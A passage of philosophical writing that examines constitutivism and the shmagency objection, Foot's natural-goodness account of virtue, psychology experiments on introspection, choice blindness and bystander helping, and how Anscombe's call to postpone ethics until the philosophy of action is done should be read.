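Pauer-Studer suggests that the categorical imperative constitutes the practice of morality, not agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn crosswise has made a mistake, but if he keeps doing it he has stopped playing chess. In the same way, a person can break moral rules and still take part in morality. This view allows for bad action, but it invites the reply that taking part in morality is then optional, as playing chess is.

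In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch imagines someone who accepts Korsgaard's view that action aims at self-constitution but doesn't care about constituting himself. If that means he isn't an agent, he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", who does things very like actions but without their aim. The rules of chess give you a reason to move your knight in a certain way only if you have a reason to play. Enoch argues that constitutivists likewise need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and that they can't find it in the aims of agency, because the shmagent doesn't care about those aims.

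Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that nobody can step out of agency as people step out of chess. Playing chess is a way of acting, and so is taking part in any other practice. Someone who wonders whether chess is worth playing can stop playing while she decides. But if she wonders whether to be an agent, she is looking for reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is an agent while she weighs it up. There may be creatures with no interest in reasons, but they can't raise objections. Ferrero says that if one of them happened to make the sounds of Enoch's speech, it would be no more of a threat than a parrot that had learned them.

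Enoch also suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, as someone might play chess by making correct moves while waiting for a chance to leave. Ferrero answers that pretending to play chess is itself something a person does intentionally, so nobody could pretend to be an agent without being one.

Enoch (2010), in *Shmagency Revisited*, replied that this treats his shmagent as an opponent to defeat, when the shmagent only illustrates a problem that we have ourselves. He compares the shmagent to a philosopher who argues, in a paper, that writing papers instead of books corrupts the mind. She may be inconsistent, but if her argument is good, it still applies to everyone else who writes papers. He argues that the norms of agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Ferrero accepts that an agent can still raise doubts about agency from inside it, and claims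 only that nobody has yet shown that those doubts succeed.

Two later papers disagree about how much this matters. *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) grants that it is self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but argues that replies like Ferrero's overlook shmagents who are already outside agency and considering whether to enter it. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, holds that constitutivism could survive even if there were no reason to be an agent. That seems right as a response to the demand for such a reason. A person who has beliefs can be criticized for holding false ones, whether or not she had a reason to have beliefs at all.

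A greater problem is that Ferrero defends agency in a very thin sense, as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. The robbers have this capacity, and Ferrero leaves open whether any substantive norm follows from it. They seem to have easily abandoned agency in Korsgaard's sense, which includes a concern for what everyone could share. To meet Anscombe's demand for an explanation of what is bad about an unjust man, constitutivists would have to find an aim that the robbers have simply because they act, and show that robbing someone defeats this aim even when the robbery succeeds. They would also have to connect this failure with what the robbers did to their victim, since the victim's complaint is probably not that the robbers lacked unity.

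### Setiya's missing standard

Kieran Setiya thinks there is no such aim. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues that to act for a reason is to be moved partly by a belief about why one is acting. A woman who lights a cigarette because she is bored has such a belief, but she needn't think that boredom is a good reason to smoke, as he argued against the guise of the good. If acting for a reason involves no more than this, then agency provides no standard by which she has reasoned well or badly. Belief does come with a standard by which we can criticise a careless believer, because whoever believes something takes it to be true.

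Setiya concludes that philosophers cannot find a standard of practical reason that is independent of ethics. On his view, reasoning well about what to do is just reasoning as someone with a good character would. So Williams's callous husband reasons badly because he gives no weight to his wife's misery, even if he breaks no rule that kind and callous people are equally committed to.

But the robber who forgets the getaway car seems to reason badly whatever we think of his character. In "Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason" (2007), Setiya treats this as a fault in the robber's beliefs. If intending to rob the bank involves believing that he will, and he believes that he can't do it without a car, he ought to believe that he will get one. Yet he doesn't intend to get one and has no other reason to expect that he will. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that intending to do something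 involves believing that you will do it, which Davidson's carbon-copy example puts in doubt.

The argument against finding a standard in agency also depends on Setiya's account of acting for a reason. Velleman will say that Setiya has left out the aim of making sense, and Tenenbaum will say that he has left out the apparent good. They have to show that the bored smoker must have such an aim. If Setiya is right, the philosophy of action helps ethics by showing that justice doesn't have to pass a more basic test of rationality. But it doesn't explain why a good character includes justice.

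### The wolf hunts in packs

Anscombe thought that nobody in her day could supply that explanation. Near the end of "Modern Moral Philosophy", she wrote that philosophy had a huge gap, which needed to be filled by an account of human nature, human action, virtue and, above all, flourishing. She suggested that human beings, considered as creatures who think and choose, might "have" certain virtues in the way they have a certain number of teeth. They have that number as a species, though the average person has fewer because people lose teeth. She added that a norm of this kind is no longer much like a law.

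Michael Thompson explained the logic of such claims in "The Representation of Life" (1995), which became part of his book *Life and Action* (2008). He calls sentences like "the wolf hunts in packs" *natural-historical judgements*. They can be true even if some or most members of the species are exceptions. A lone wolf doesn't refute the sentence about wolves, and "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true although most mayflies die before they can breed.

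Thompson also points out that these judgements can be combined. If the wolf has four legs and the wolf has keen hearing, then the wolf has both. But if most wolves have one feature and most have another, it doesn't follow that most have both. A long list of these judgements will still be a true description of how wolves live, even if no living wolf fits all of it.

Foot used these judgements in *Natural Goodness* to explain what a defect is. One of her examples is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt. We can set out the inference like this:

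1. The wolf hunts in packs.
2. Hunting in packs is how the wolf gets its food.
3. So a wolf needs to take part in the hunt.
4. This wolf eats what the others kill and never takes part.
5. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

The second step is necessary because some features play no part in an animal's life. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but if the patch does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one is unusual, not defective. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how well this particular wolf is doing, since it may be the best-fed animal in the pack. Similarly, a slow deer is defective even if a faster one happens to run into a trap.

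### The sleeping man

Foot thought that moral judgements about people have the same structure. She took from Anscombe the observation that people often need to get one another to do things without force, and can do so by making promises. Much human good depends on people being able to rely on one another's word. So someone who breaks her word whenever it suits her has a defect, as the wolf does. Foot located this defect in the promise-breaker's will, because it shows in what that person counts as a reason.

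The judgement applies even when breaking a promise would do no harm. Foot retells a story about the nineteenth-century explorer Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a man working for him that he would never photograph him. One day Maclay could have photographed the man in his sleep without his ever knowing, but he didn't. Foot thinks Maclay would have acted badly if he had taken the picture.

Foot measures human lives by more than survival and reproduction. People also need friendship, language, stories and laws, and someone who chooses not to have children isn't defective for that reason. But Foot then has to say what human flourishing is, and Anscombe had called this the most doubtful of the missing concepts. It is hard to believe that a man who is hungry, in pain and friendless is flourishing because he is just. On the ancient view Anscombe described, avoiding injustice may leave him worse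 off in inessential ways, but acting unjustly would spoil what is essential to his life.

Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who wrote to his parents that he was to be executed for refusing to join the SS. She doesn't claim that he flourished, but she suggests that he could not have found happiness by joining either, given what he would have had to do. This is believable about him, but other young men joined and later thought that they had lived well. To deny that they flourished, Foot has to count the pursuit of good ends as part of flourishing, so she can't use flourishing as an independent test of which traits are virtues.

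### Lions, sunfish and swindlers

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, and the females then become ready to mate sooner. "The male lion kills the cubs of the males he replaces" seems as good a natural-historical judgement as the one about wolves, so a lion who spared the cubs would be defective. A parallel conclusion about human beings would be more troubling, because they have often been cruel to outsiders, and their cruelty may have helped them to leave descendants. William FitzPatrick argues in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that the traits natural selection produces ultimately serve the replication of genes rather than the flourishing of the organisms that have them.

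Foot replies that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the history of the species, whereas she is talking about the part a trait plays in the lives of its present members. Long before Darwin, people could describe how wolves live without making any claim about the wolf's ancestors. The reply is fair, since an explanation of how cruelty spread doesn't show that people live well by being cruel. But it gives us no way to choose between "human beings keep their promises" and "human beings break their promises when they can get away with it", since we can observe plenty of both.

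Useful vices make the choice harder. Some male bluegill sunfish build nests and guard them, but others mature early, build nothing, and dart into those nests to fertilise the eggs. These males depend on the builders, yet a biologist wouldn't call them defective, because sneaking is one of the ways in which bluegill males live. A swindler might likewise argue that swindling is one of the ways in which humans live. Foot's wolf, which hangs back from the hunt, is defective only if hanging back isn't also one of the ways in which wolves live.

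One reply is that human beings, unlike fish, live by giving one another reasons, and the swindler has to hide his reasons from his victims. This difference is real, but it counts against him only if a good human life is one that a person could explain openly to the people it affects, and we can't learn that by watching what people do. Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) has a similar difficulty. She says that social animals are good specimens if they are well equipped for survival, for continuing the species, for enjoyment and freedom from pain, and for the good functioning of their group. She adds that the characteristic human way of living is to do what we can *rightly* see that we have reason to do. A raider who is loyal to his own people might meet the first four standards, so she has to rely on the word "rightly" to exclude him.

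Thompson gives a deeper reply in "Apprehending Human Form" (2004). He thinks that our knowledge of how human beings live, unlike our knowledge of wolves, doesn't come only from observation. As humans, we have some knowledge of this form of life from the inside, rather as Anscombe's agent knows what she is doing without watching herself. This would explain why field notes about human behaviour don't settle anything. But Anscombe's shopper can discover his mistake by looking in his bag and finding margarine instead of butter. It is unclear what would show a person that she was mistaken about human life, and the swindler can be just as sure of his own view of it.

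### A wolf that can reason

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell imagines that wolves acquire reason, and that one of them wonders why he should bother to hunt when he could eat what the others catch. The wolf already knows that wolves need to hunt together, and wants to know why that should decide what *he* does. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, similarly points out that we may have good reason to destroy a knife that is excellent of its kind if somebody could use it to kill. A swindler can likewise agree that he is a poor specimen of humanity and ask why that should affect what he does.

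Foot answers that the swindler still assumes, as she once did, that his reasons must come from his own desires or interests. On her later view, recognising the right reasons is itself part of being a good human being. Someone who asks why he should act as a good human being would is therefore asking for a reason to do what he already has reason to do. Setiya reaches much the same conclusion about practical reason without appealing to the species. Foot's answer leaves the swindler no neutral standpoint from which to judge justice. But if he replies that a creature with his intelligence reasons well by living off others, Foot has to show that he is wrong about human life, and she again faces the problem raised by the sunfish.

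Korsgaard objects to the Aristotelian approach on different grounds. She sees some basis in Aristotle for thinking that the virtues are standards that make an agent what she is. But she denies that, on his view, an agent makes *herself* into an agent by living up to them, and concludes that he can't explain why people are morally responsible. We don't blame a wolf, for example, for being a poor hunter. Foot can reply that she means defects in what people do voluntarily, for reasons. Missing an appointment because you are in hospital, or taking a neighbour's umbrella by mistake, doesn't show a defect of will.

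The reply is good, but to use it Foot needs an account of when an action is voluntary or intentional, and of how agents' reasons affect what they do. Natural-historical judgements don't provide one. They also don't explain how a trait such as justice is related to the acts that display it, even assuming that people have such stable traits, which some psychologists doubt. Anscombe asked for both accounts.

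Anscombe probably would not have asked Foot to make the swindler care, just as she did not expect the word "unjust" to move a customer who didn't mind being unjust. But she wanted an explanation of why an unjust man is a bad man. To give one, Foot and Thompson would have to say what could show someone that his view of human life was mistaken, without assuming that he ought to be just.

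## What do experiments show about why people act?

Foot's account of justice assumes that people can have stable character traits, and Anscombe's account of intention assumes that agents usually know what they are doing and why. Some psychology experiments seem to count against both assumptions. These experiments are famous, but many are small, and some have not replicated well.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

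In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

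They also had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the chance of the expected answer, which for the detergent was Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. In another study, half the students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was warm, and half watched one in which he was cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating, and they thought it had made them dislike him. But his accent was the same in both versions, so their dislike of him had probably made the accent irritating.

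Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, not by observing what happened in their minds. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. If you say you dislike a stranger because he hit you, you are right, but any onlooker could have said the same. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the situation.

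The evidence is thinner than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes, and were not sure why it occurred. They also could not tell whether position had decided any particular shopper's choice, because some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme had continued its work.

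### The wrong photograph

Some of the same researchers had already found a way to catch people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

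People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), and counting every later sign of detection raised the total to no more than 26%. Most people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained a real choice. Some mentioned features that only the new face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

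Other researchers have found the effect, but its size varies widely. In *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis that extends the work to taste and smell, people detected at most a third of the switches. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people caught 34% of switches between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people who had rated how sympathetic something seemed caught 40.5% of the ratings that the researchers altered. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people caught 19% of the manipulations as they happened, but 61% at some point.

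The last result suggests that some people notice and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments. In the first, people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the switches. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. They picked out 83% of the switches they had not reported, and rarely picked out pairs that had not been switched. Nine of the ten people who had said nothing during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. People's pupils also widened at the switched pictures whether or not they spoke up, as pupils do when people are surprised.

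With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, people later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Some of them may therefore really have missed the change, although their widened pupils suggest that they registered something. The experiments also involved no sleight of hand, and it is easier to suspect a computer error than to believe that the card in your hand has changed. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable, so some of the silence in the original study may have been trust or politeness. The figure of 13% therefore probably understates how much people know about their choices.

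### What the shopper knows

The stocking study does not challenge Anscombe's account of practical knowledge. The woman knows, without observing herself, that she is choosing a pair of stockings to answer a survey, and nothing in the experiment suggests that she is wrong. She does not know what made that pair look best to her, but Anscombe never said that she would. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more about their own plans than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics about the stocking study confuse the process of deciding, which people might be able to introspect, with the causes of that process.

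Suppose the woman says she chose the pair because its knit was finer. None of the pairs had a finer knit, but a person can act on a false consideration, as Nora would if she drove Tom to an appointment the hospital had cancelled. If the last pair's position made its knit look finer, and she chose it for that reason, she has stated her motivating reason correctly. But she may have just reached for the last pair and invented the reason when the interviewer asked for one. Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons only after the choice, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

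Choice blindness is more awkward for Anscombe. She can say that a man who points to a blonde woman knows which face he is pointing to, and that the trick only gives him a false belief about what he did a few seconds ago, which is easy to forget or be misled about. But if he then sincerely says he chose the woman for her dark hair, he is answering the question "Why?" in Anscombe's sense, and his answer cannot be right. His choice was still intentional, so her criterion classifies it correctly, but we can't rely on his answer to tell us his reason, however readily he gives it.

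The defence fails most clearly where we want to know someone's motive. A student who saw the cold teacher might later sit on a committee and vote against hiring him. She would know that she was voting against him and that she wanted the department to hire somebody else. But she might believe that she objected only to his accent, when in fact she objected to it because she disliked him. Whether her vote was fair would depend on her motive, and she would be wrong about that. Results like these make it hard to accept Anscombe's view that people never have hidden reasons.

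People can sometimes explain their own choices well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine features such as size or plot, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to work out how much each feature had actually mattered. The average correlation between these results and people's reports was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Experts on decision-making had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

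This study also meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson had set. In the other two studies, observers saw somebody else's choices and were paid for describing accurately how that person had made them. They did worse than the people who had made the choices, who were not paid for accuracy. So people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour or from common knowledge. They were much less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or looked only at the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The task also made accuracy easier, because the researchers listed the relevant features and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers had no such help, and their choice depended on something that nobody would think of as a reason.

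In principle, we could use the same method on Nora. If a hundred neighbours asked her for lifts, and only some had property to sell, we could find out how much the property mattered to her. That would show what usually moves her, but not what moved her on the day she drove Tom. In using the method, we also assume that a feature matters to someone if her choices vary with it. A causalist will find that assumption natural, but someone who thinks reasons are not causes will say the method measures something else. We could not settle their disagreement with better data about lifts.

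### Seminarians in a hurry

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help if others are present. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to go and help. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying that it had not. This kind of ignorance matters more than not knowing why one chose a pair of stockings, because it concerns whether people are as kind as they think.

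In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Daniel Batson studied students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They asked some to give a short talk on jobs for seminary graduates and others to give one on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men walk past an injured traveller and a foreigner stops to help. Each student had to walk to another building, and the experimenter told him that he was late, that he was just on time, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

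Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. Five of the eight with time to spare helped, as did ten of the 22 who were just on time and only one of the ten who were late. The students' answers to questions about their religious outlook did not predict who helped. Of those on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but in such a small sample this difference could easily have been due to chance.

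Readers often conclude that thinking about the parable made no difference. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data do not support this, since a difference of 24 percentage points would be large if it were real. The figure for the late students is also uncertain. If one person in a group of ten helps, the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The experiment gives fair evidence that hurry reduces helping, but not a precise estimate of how much.

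For *Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1972), Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping centres and watched 41 callers. As each caller left, a woman nearby dropped a folder full of papers. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick them up, compared with only one of the 25 who had not. If finding a dime could make that much difference, it was hard to believe that character had much influence on whether people helped.

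This result has not held up. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the study with 50 callers in 1974 and found no connection between finding a dime and helping. In 1977, James Weyant and Russell Clark also found no reliable effect. A good mood may still make people more helpful, as Michael Carlson, Ventura Charlin and Norman Miller concluded in 1988 from a review of many experiments. But the telephone study is no longer good evidence that a dime can turn almost everyone from unhelpful to helpful.

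The evidence about bystanders is stronger. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, although the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. A person in trouble may still be likely to get help in a crowd, because more people could provide it. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

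### The case against character

Gilbert Harman used such experiments against virtue ethics in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris developed the argument in *Lack of Character* (2002). It runs roughly like this:

1. If someone has a virtue such as compassion, she will reliably act compassionately in many different situations that call for it.
2. If many people had such traits, differences between people would do much to explain who helps, and trivial features of the situation would do little.
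3. In experiments, trivial features of the situation make a large difference, and measures of personality predict little.
4. So few people have traits of this sort, and it is a mistake to base ethics on them.

Harman suggested that there may be no character traits at all, as people ordinarily think of them. Doris, more moderately, thought that people do have *local* traits, such as honesty in exams, but that these don't amount to a general honesty that would also show when a shopkeeper gives them too much change. He relied partly on a study from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children's behaviour on one kind of test correlated only about 0.23 with their behaviour on another.

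Doris drew the practical lesson that if a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away, you should decline, even if you trust your character to keep you loyal. He thinks the wine and the candles will probably influence you more than your character will. This seems good advice, but a defender of virtue can agree with it, because somebody who cares about her marriage and knows her own weaknesses has a reason to stay at home.

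The third step is less secure than it looks. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted some famous experimental results into correlations to compare them with results about personality. The effect of hurry on the seminarians was about 0.39, and the effect of the number of bystanders was about 0.38. Psychologists sceptical about traits had dismissed personality because it seldom predicted a single act with a correlation above 0.3 or 0.4. By that standard, these situations don't predict much either. Most of the differences in who helped remain unexplained, and some may be due to character.

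### Nine tests instead of one

Another reply is that one act is a poor test of a trait. A generous man may refuse a beggar because he is tired or has just been robbed, and a good student may do badly in one exam. If we average over many acts, such accidents tend to cancel out. There is a standard formula for how much this helps. If any two tests correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* such tests will correlate with the average of *k* others at

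*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For the schoolchildren, *r* was 0.23. With nine tests in each set, the formula gives 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. So the data Doris cites against general honesty imply that some children are considerably more honest than others when we look at enough of their behaviour.

Later studies of adults support the general point. William Fleeson (2001) asked people to describe how they were behaving several times a day for two or three weeks. The same person was talkative one moment and silent the next, but her average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) combined 15 such studies and found that people's scores on personality questionnaires correlated with their average behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56.

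These correlations show that people differ in lasting ways, but not that anybody has a virtue. The adults in Fleeson's studies reported on their own behaviour, and the traits were broad ones such as extraversion, not justice or courage. A high correlation also measures only how consistently people rank against one another. If everyone in a town were dishonest, some could still be reliably less dishonest than others. And an average can hide the acts that matter most. A treasurer who is honest about small sums every day but steals her charity's reserves once would still have a high average for honesty.

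### Which acts would a kind person do?

Many defenders of virtue ethics accept that most people lack the virtues, and this would not have surprised Aristotle. In most of these experiments some people did help, and perhaps a few of them were virtuous. Doris replies that if virtue is so rare, defenders of virtue ethics can no longer claim that it describes how real people live. This would be a serious loss for a philosopher who wanted to explain ordinary conduct by ordinary virtues. It matters less to Foot, who can compare just people to the few mayflies that live long enough to breed. But anyone who says that human beings *can* become just should be able to point to some who have and explain how they did so.

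Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about Errors* (2002), objects to how psychologists have measured consistency. They decided for themselves what counted as honest, and then found that people weren't consistently honest by that standard. A child who pockets some coins left in a classroom may think that finders are keepers, and one who lies to protect a friend may think that loyalty matters more. Sreenivasan argues that a fair test of a trait must use clear cases that the participant also sees as calling for that trait. The researcher describes taking the coins as stealing, but the child may have taken them intentionally without intentionally stealing them.

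Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that Harman and Doris look for separate tendencies to be helpful or honest, whereas ancient writers thought that a virtuous person's character shows in how she reasons about everything she cares about. Julia Annas similarly compares virtue to a practical skill in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). Just as a good pianist does not play every piece in the same way, a kind person does not help everybody who seems to need it. If we record only whether people stop to help, we might count a doctor on her way to an emergency as callous.

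Some evidence supports this reading of the seminary study. Batson and colleagues (1978) sent 40 undergraduates past a man who seemed to need help. Some were in a hurry, and some believed that the experimenter badly needed them. Among those in a hurry, one in ten helped if they thought their errand was important, compared with seven in ten if they thought it was unimportant. Hurrying students may therefore have felt torn between two people who were relying on them. A seminarian who walked on for this reason may have judged badly, since a groaning man probably needed him more than an audience did, but he was not simply indifferent.

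This defence does not work for the callers in the telephone study, because finding a dime is no reason to help a stranger with her papers. The appeal to practical judgement would fail if effects like that were common and large, so the failed replications matter a great deal to the argument.

The bystanders are a harder case. Latané and Darley's participants denied that the presence of other people had made any difference to them. It can be a good reason not to step in, for instance if one of the others is a nurse, but participants who had left the matter to someone better qualified could presumably have said so. Maria Merritt, Doris and Harman argue in *Character* (2010) that much of what moves people conflicts with what they would endorse on reflection, and here this seems right. Annas can reply that virtue is a skill these people had not yet learned, but then she needs evidence that people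 who learn it stop being influenced in this way.

Psychologists could look for that evidence by comparing trained rescuers with other bystanders, for example. They could also study what people who fail to help think they are doing. One might be waiting for somebody more capable, another might be afraid of looking foolish, and a third might not have realised that the noise was a seizure. Experiments can show how many people belong in each group, but not which of these things a kind person might do, because that depends on what kindness is and on how a person's reasons affect whether her act, or failure to act, is unkind.

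## Does the study of action have to come before ethics?

Anscombe would have told philosophers to work out how reasons affect an act before asking whether the act is kind. How reasonable her advice to banish ethics in the meantime is depends on how much she meant to stop, and her words allow at least three answers:

- A *total ban*: nobody should do any moral philosophy until the analysis is complete.
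- A *ban on systems*: philosophers may discuss particular moral questions, but should not build a general theory until then.
- *Deferred explanation*: people already know that some acts are unjust, but they have to wait for an account of why injustice makes an act or a person bad.

### How much did she lay aside?

Sandis comes closest to reading Anscombe's first thesis as a total ban. He divides present-day moral philosophy into metaethics, theories of right action, applied ethics and moral psychology, and takes the thesis to mean that nobody can do the other three at all without first doing moral psychology. Some of her wording supports this reading, since she wants ethics banished "totally" and says that part of it is "completely closed to us".

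But that part is only the positive account of justice as a virtue, and a total ban on ethics would rule out some of what Anscombe does in the same article. She attacks the moral "ought", which is metaethics, and she calls it unjust for a court to punish a man it knows to be innocent. She also credits Aristotle with doing ethics, though she finds him unclear about how virtues relate to actions. So by her own account, at least one person did ethics without an adequate philosophy of psychology.

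Someone who favours the total ban could reply that Anscombe had already lifted it by publishing *Intention*. Sandis thinks the book had supplied the account of action and intention she asks for, but calls it a moot point whether she thought so herself. She probably did not think it was enough, because in the article, which she published later, she still says that philosophers conspicuously lack what they need, and a book about intention could not have given her the account of virtue she also wanted.

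The ban on systems of ethics has better support. Cremaschi quotes a remark from *Intention* that a correct philosophical psychology is "requisite for a philosophical system of ethics". Anscombe adds that she believes she would maintain this if she thought of trying to construct one. She never did, and Deng (2024) concludes in *The Moral Philosophy of Elizabeth Anscombe* that her work on ethics does not form a system. If she objected only to systems, she could keep writing about war, promises and euthanasia without breaking her own rule.

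Cremaschi suspects that Anscombe combined two ideas about how long philosophers would have to wait. One came from Wittgenstein, who thought that philosophical problems disappear once we describe our language properly. On that view ethics is over, and her "until" means "never". The other came from Thomism, which regards modern philosophy as a corruption of something sound that philosophers could recover. The Thomist idea fits her article better, since she still hopes in it that philosophers will eventually study ethics.

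Deferred explanation fits her argument best, since she says present-day philosophy requires an *explanation* of how an unjust man is a bad man. It also fits much of her later writing. In "Authority in Morals" (1962) she denied that any moral truths can be learned only by revelation. Someone might learn from scripture that an act is wrong, but this is the kind of truth that people can find out by reasoning. She did not say that they would need a theory of action to do so.

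She did not put off all explanation, though. In "On Promising and its Justice" (1969) she explained why people need the practice of promising, in the way that Foot later took up. But her explanation doesn't show how being a just person is connected with keeping a particular promise, the sort of connection she had said nobody could yet explain.

Her later writing also shows that some particular judgements, as well as their explanations, have to wait for the study of action. In "War and Murder" (1961) she complained that Catholic writers had come to think of an intention as an inner act that people can produce at will, so that a man could make anything lawful by "directing" his intention. One of her examples is a husband who regularly withdraws during sex and tells himself that he intends not to ejaculate, but usually does and calls it an accident. Anscombe rejected this excuse because it depends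 on that view of intention, which she thought was mistaken.

Cremaschi uses her own theory against her. He thinks that if an action has many levels of description, and people's purposes run through all of them, we should morally judge a couple's whole married life rather than a single sexual act. In that case, her distinction between contraception and periodic abstinence seems unjustified. Whoever is right, they disagree about what the action is, so neither can say that the verdict is plain before anyone has studied action. By contrast, nobody disputes what a court is doing when it hangs a man it knows to be innocent. So deferred explanation is the best of the three readings, but it is true only of the plain cases.

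It is also not obvious what Anscombe was banishing, but presumably it was the verdict "morally wrong" and the theories that people build on it, not every description that is to someone's discredit. In the grocer example, she moves from plain facts to bilking, which is a vice but also something some customers do. Anyone who describes what people do will use such words, even if they aren't doing ethics. Wiseman points out that which words apply depends on how a creature lives. Discoveries about the social lives of apes might convince us that one ape really does supply another, but a cat negotiates with a dog over a basket only figuratively.

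### Rawls's order of work

The American political philosopher John Rawls recommended a different order. In *The Independence of Moral Theory*, Rawls (1975) described how he thought philosophers could best pursue, "for the present anyway", a central part of their subject that he called *moral theory*. It compares how whole moral conceptions, such as utilitarianism and Kant's, arrange the ideas of right, good and moral worth. A theorist begins with judgements she is confident about, for example that slavery is unjust. She looks for principles that would account for them, and adjusts both until they fit together.

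Philosophers had often assumed that before doing ethics they must settle what moral words mean, how anyone could know moral truths, and what a person is. Rawls pointed out that the theory of meaning had depended on the work of logicians from Gottlob Frege to Kurt Gödel, and he thought that moral philosophy might likewise depend on a better understanding of moral conceptions. His main example from the philosophy of mind was personal identity. If a woman at seventy has little connection with herself at twenty, it may seem to matter less whether benefits and burdens are fairly spread between lives, which would favour utilitarianism. Rawls answered that how closely the stages of a life are connected depends partly on the moral conception a society lives by. So a theorist can't establish the facts about persons first and then derive the right moral conception from them.

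Rawls and Anscombe both start from judgements that people already trust. But Rawls thought that theorists could then put these judgements in order, which contradicts the ban on systems. He seems to be right about social institutions. We can ask whether a tax system is fair to the poorest people without knowing what any legislator intended by it.

It is less clear that he is right about what individuals do. Personal identity was not one of the concepts that Anscombe wanted philosophers to study first, and nothing in his argument about it carries over to intention. Sandis holds that this argument leaves her claim untouched. Even if much of moral theory is independent of philosophical psychology, he thinks we should expect a theory of right *action* to cover how an action is related to its motive, its intention and its consequences. He finds that most recent theories don't. They give a necessary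 and sufficient condition for an act to be right, but hardly any account of what an act is.

Suppose a man gives money to a charity to impress the people watching. W. D. Ross distinguished between the thing done and the doing of it from a certain motive, so he could say the man does the right thing but doesn't act well. Anscombe, as Sandis reads her, has to say the man does something that is right under one description and wrong under another. Sandis himself thinks the man does one right thing, giving money, and one wrong thing, showing off.

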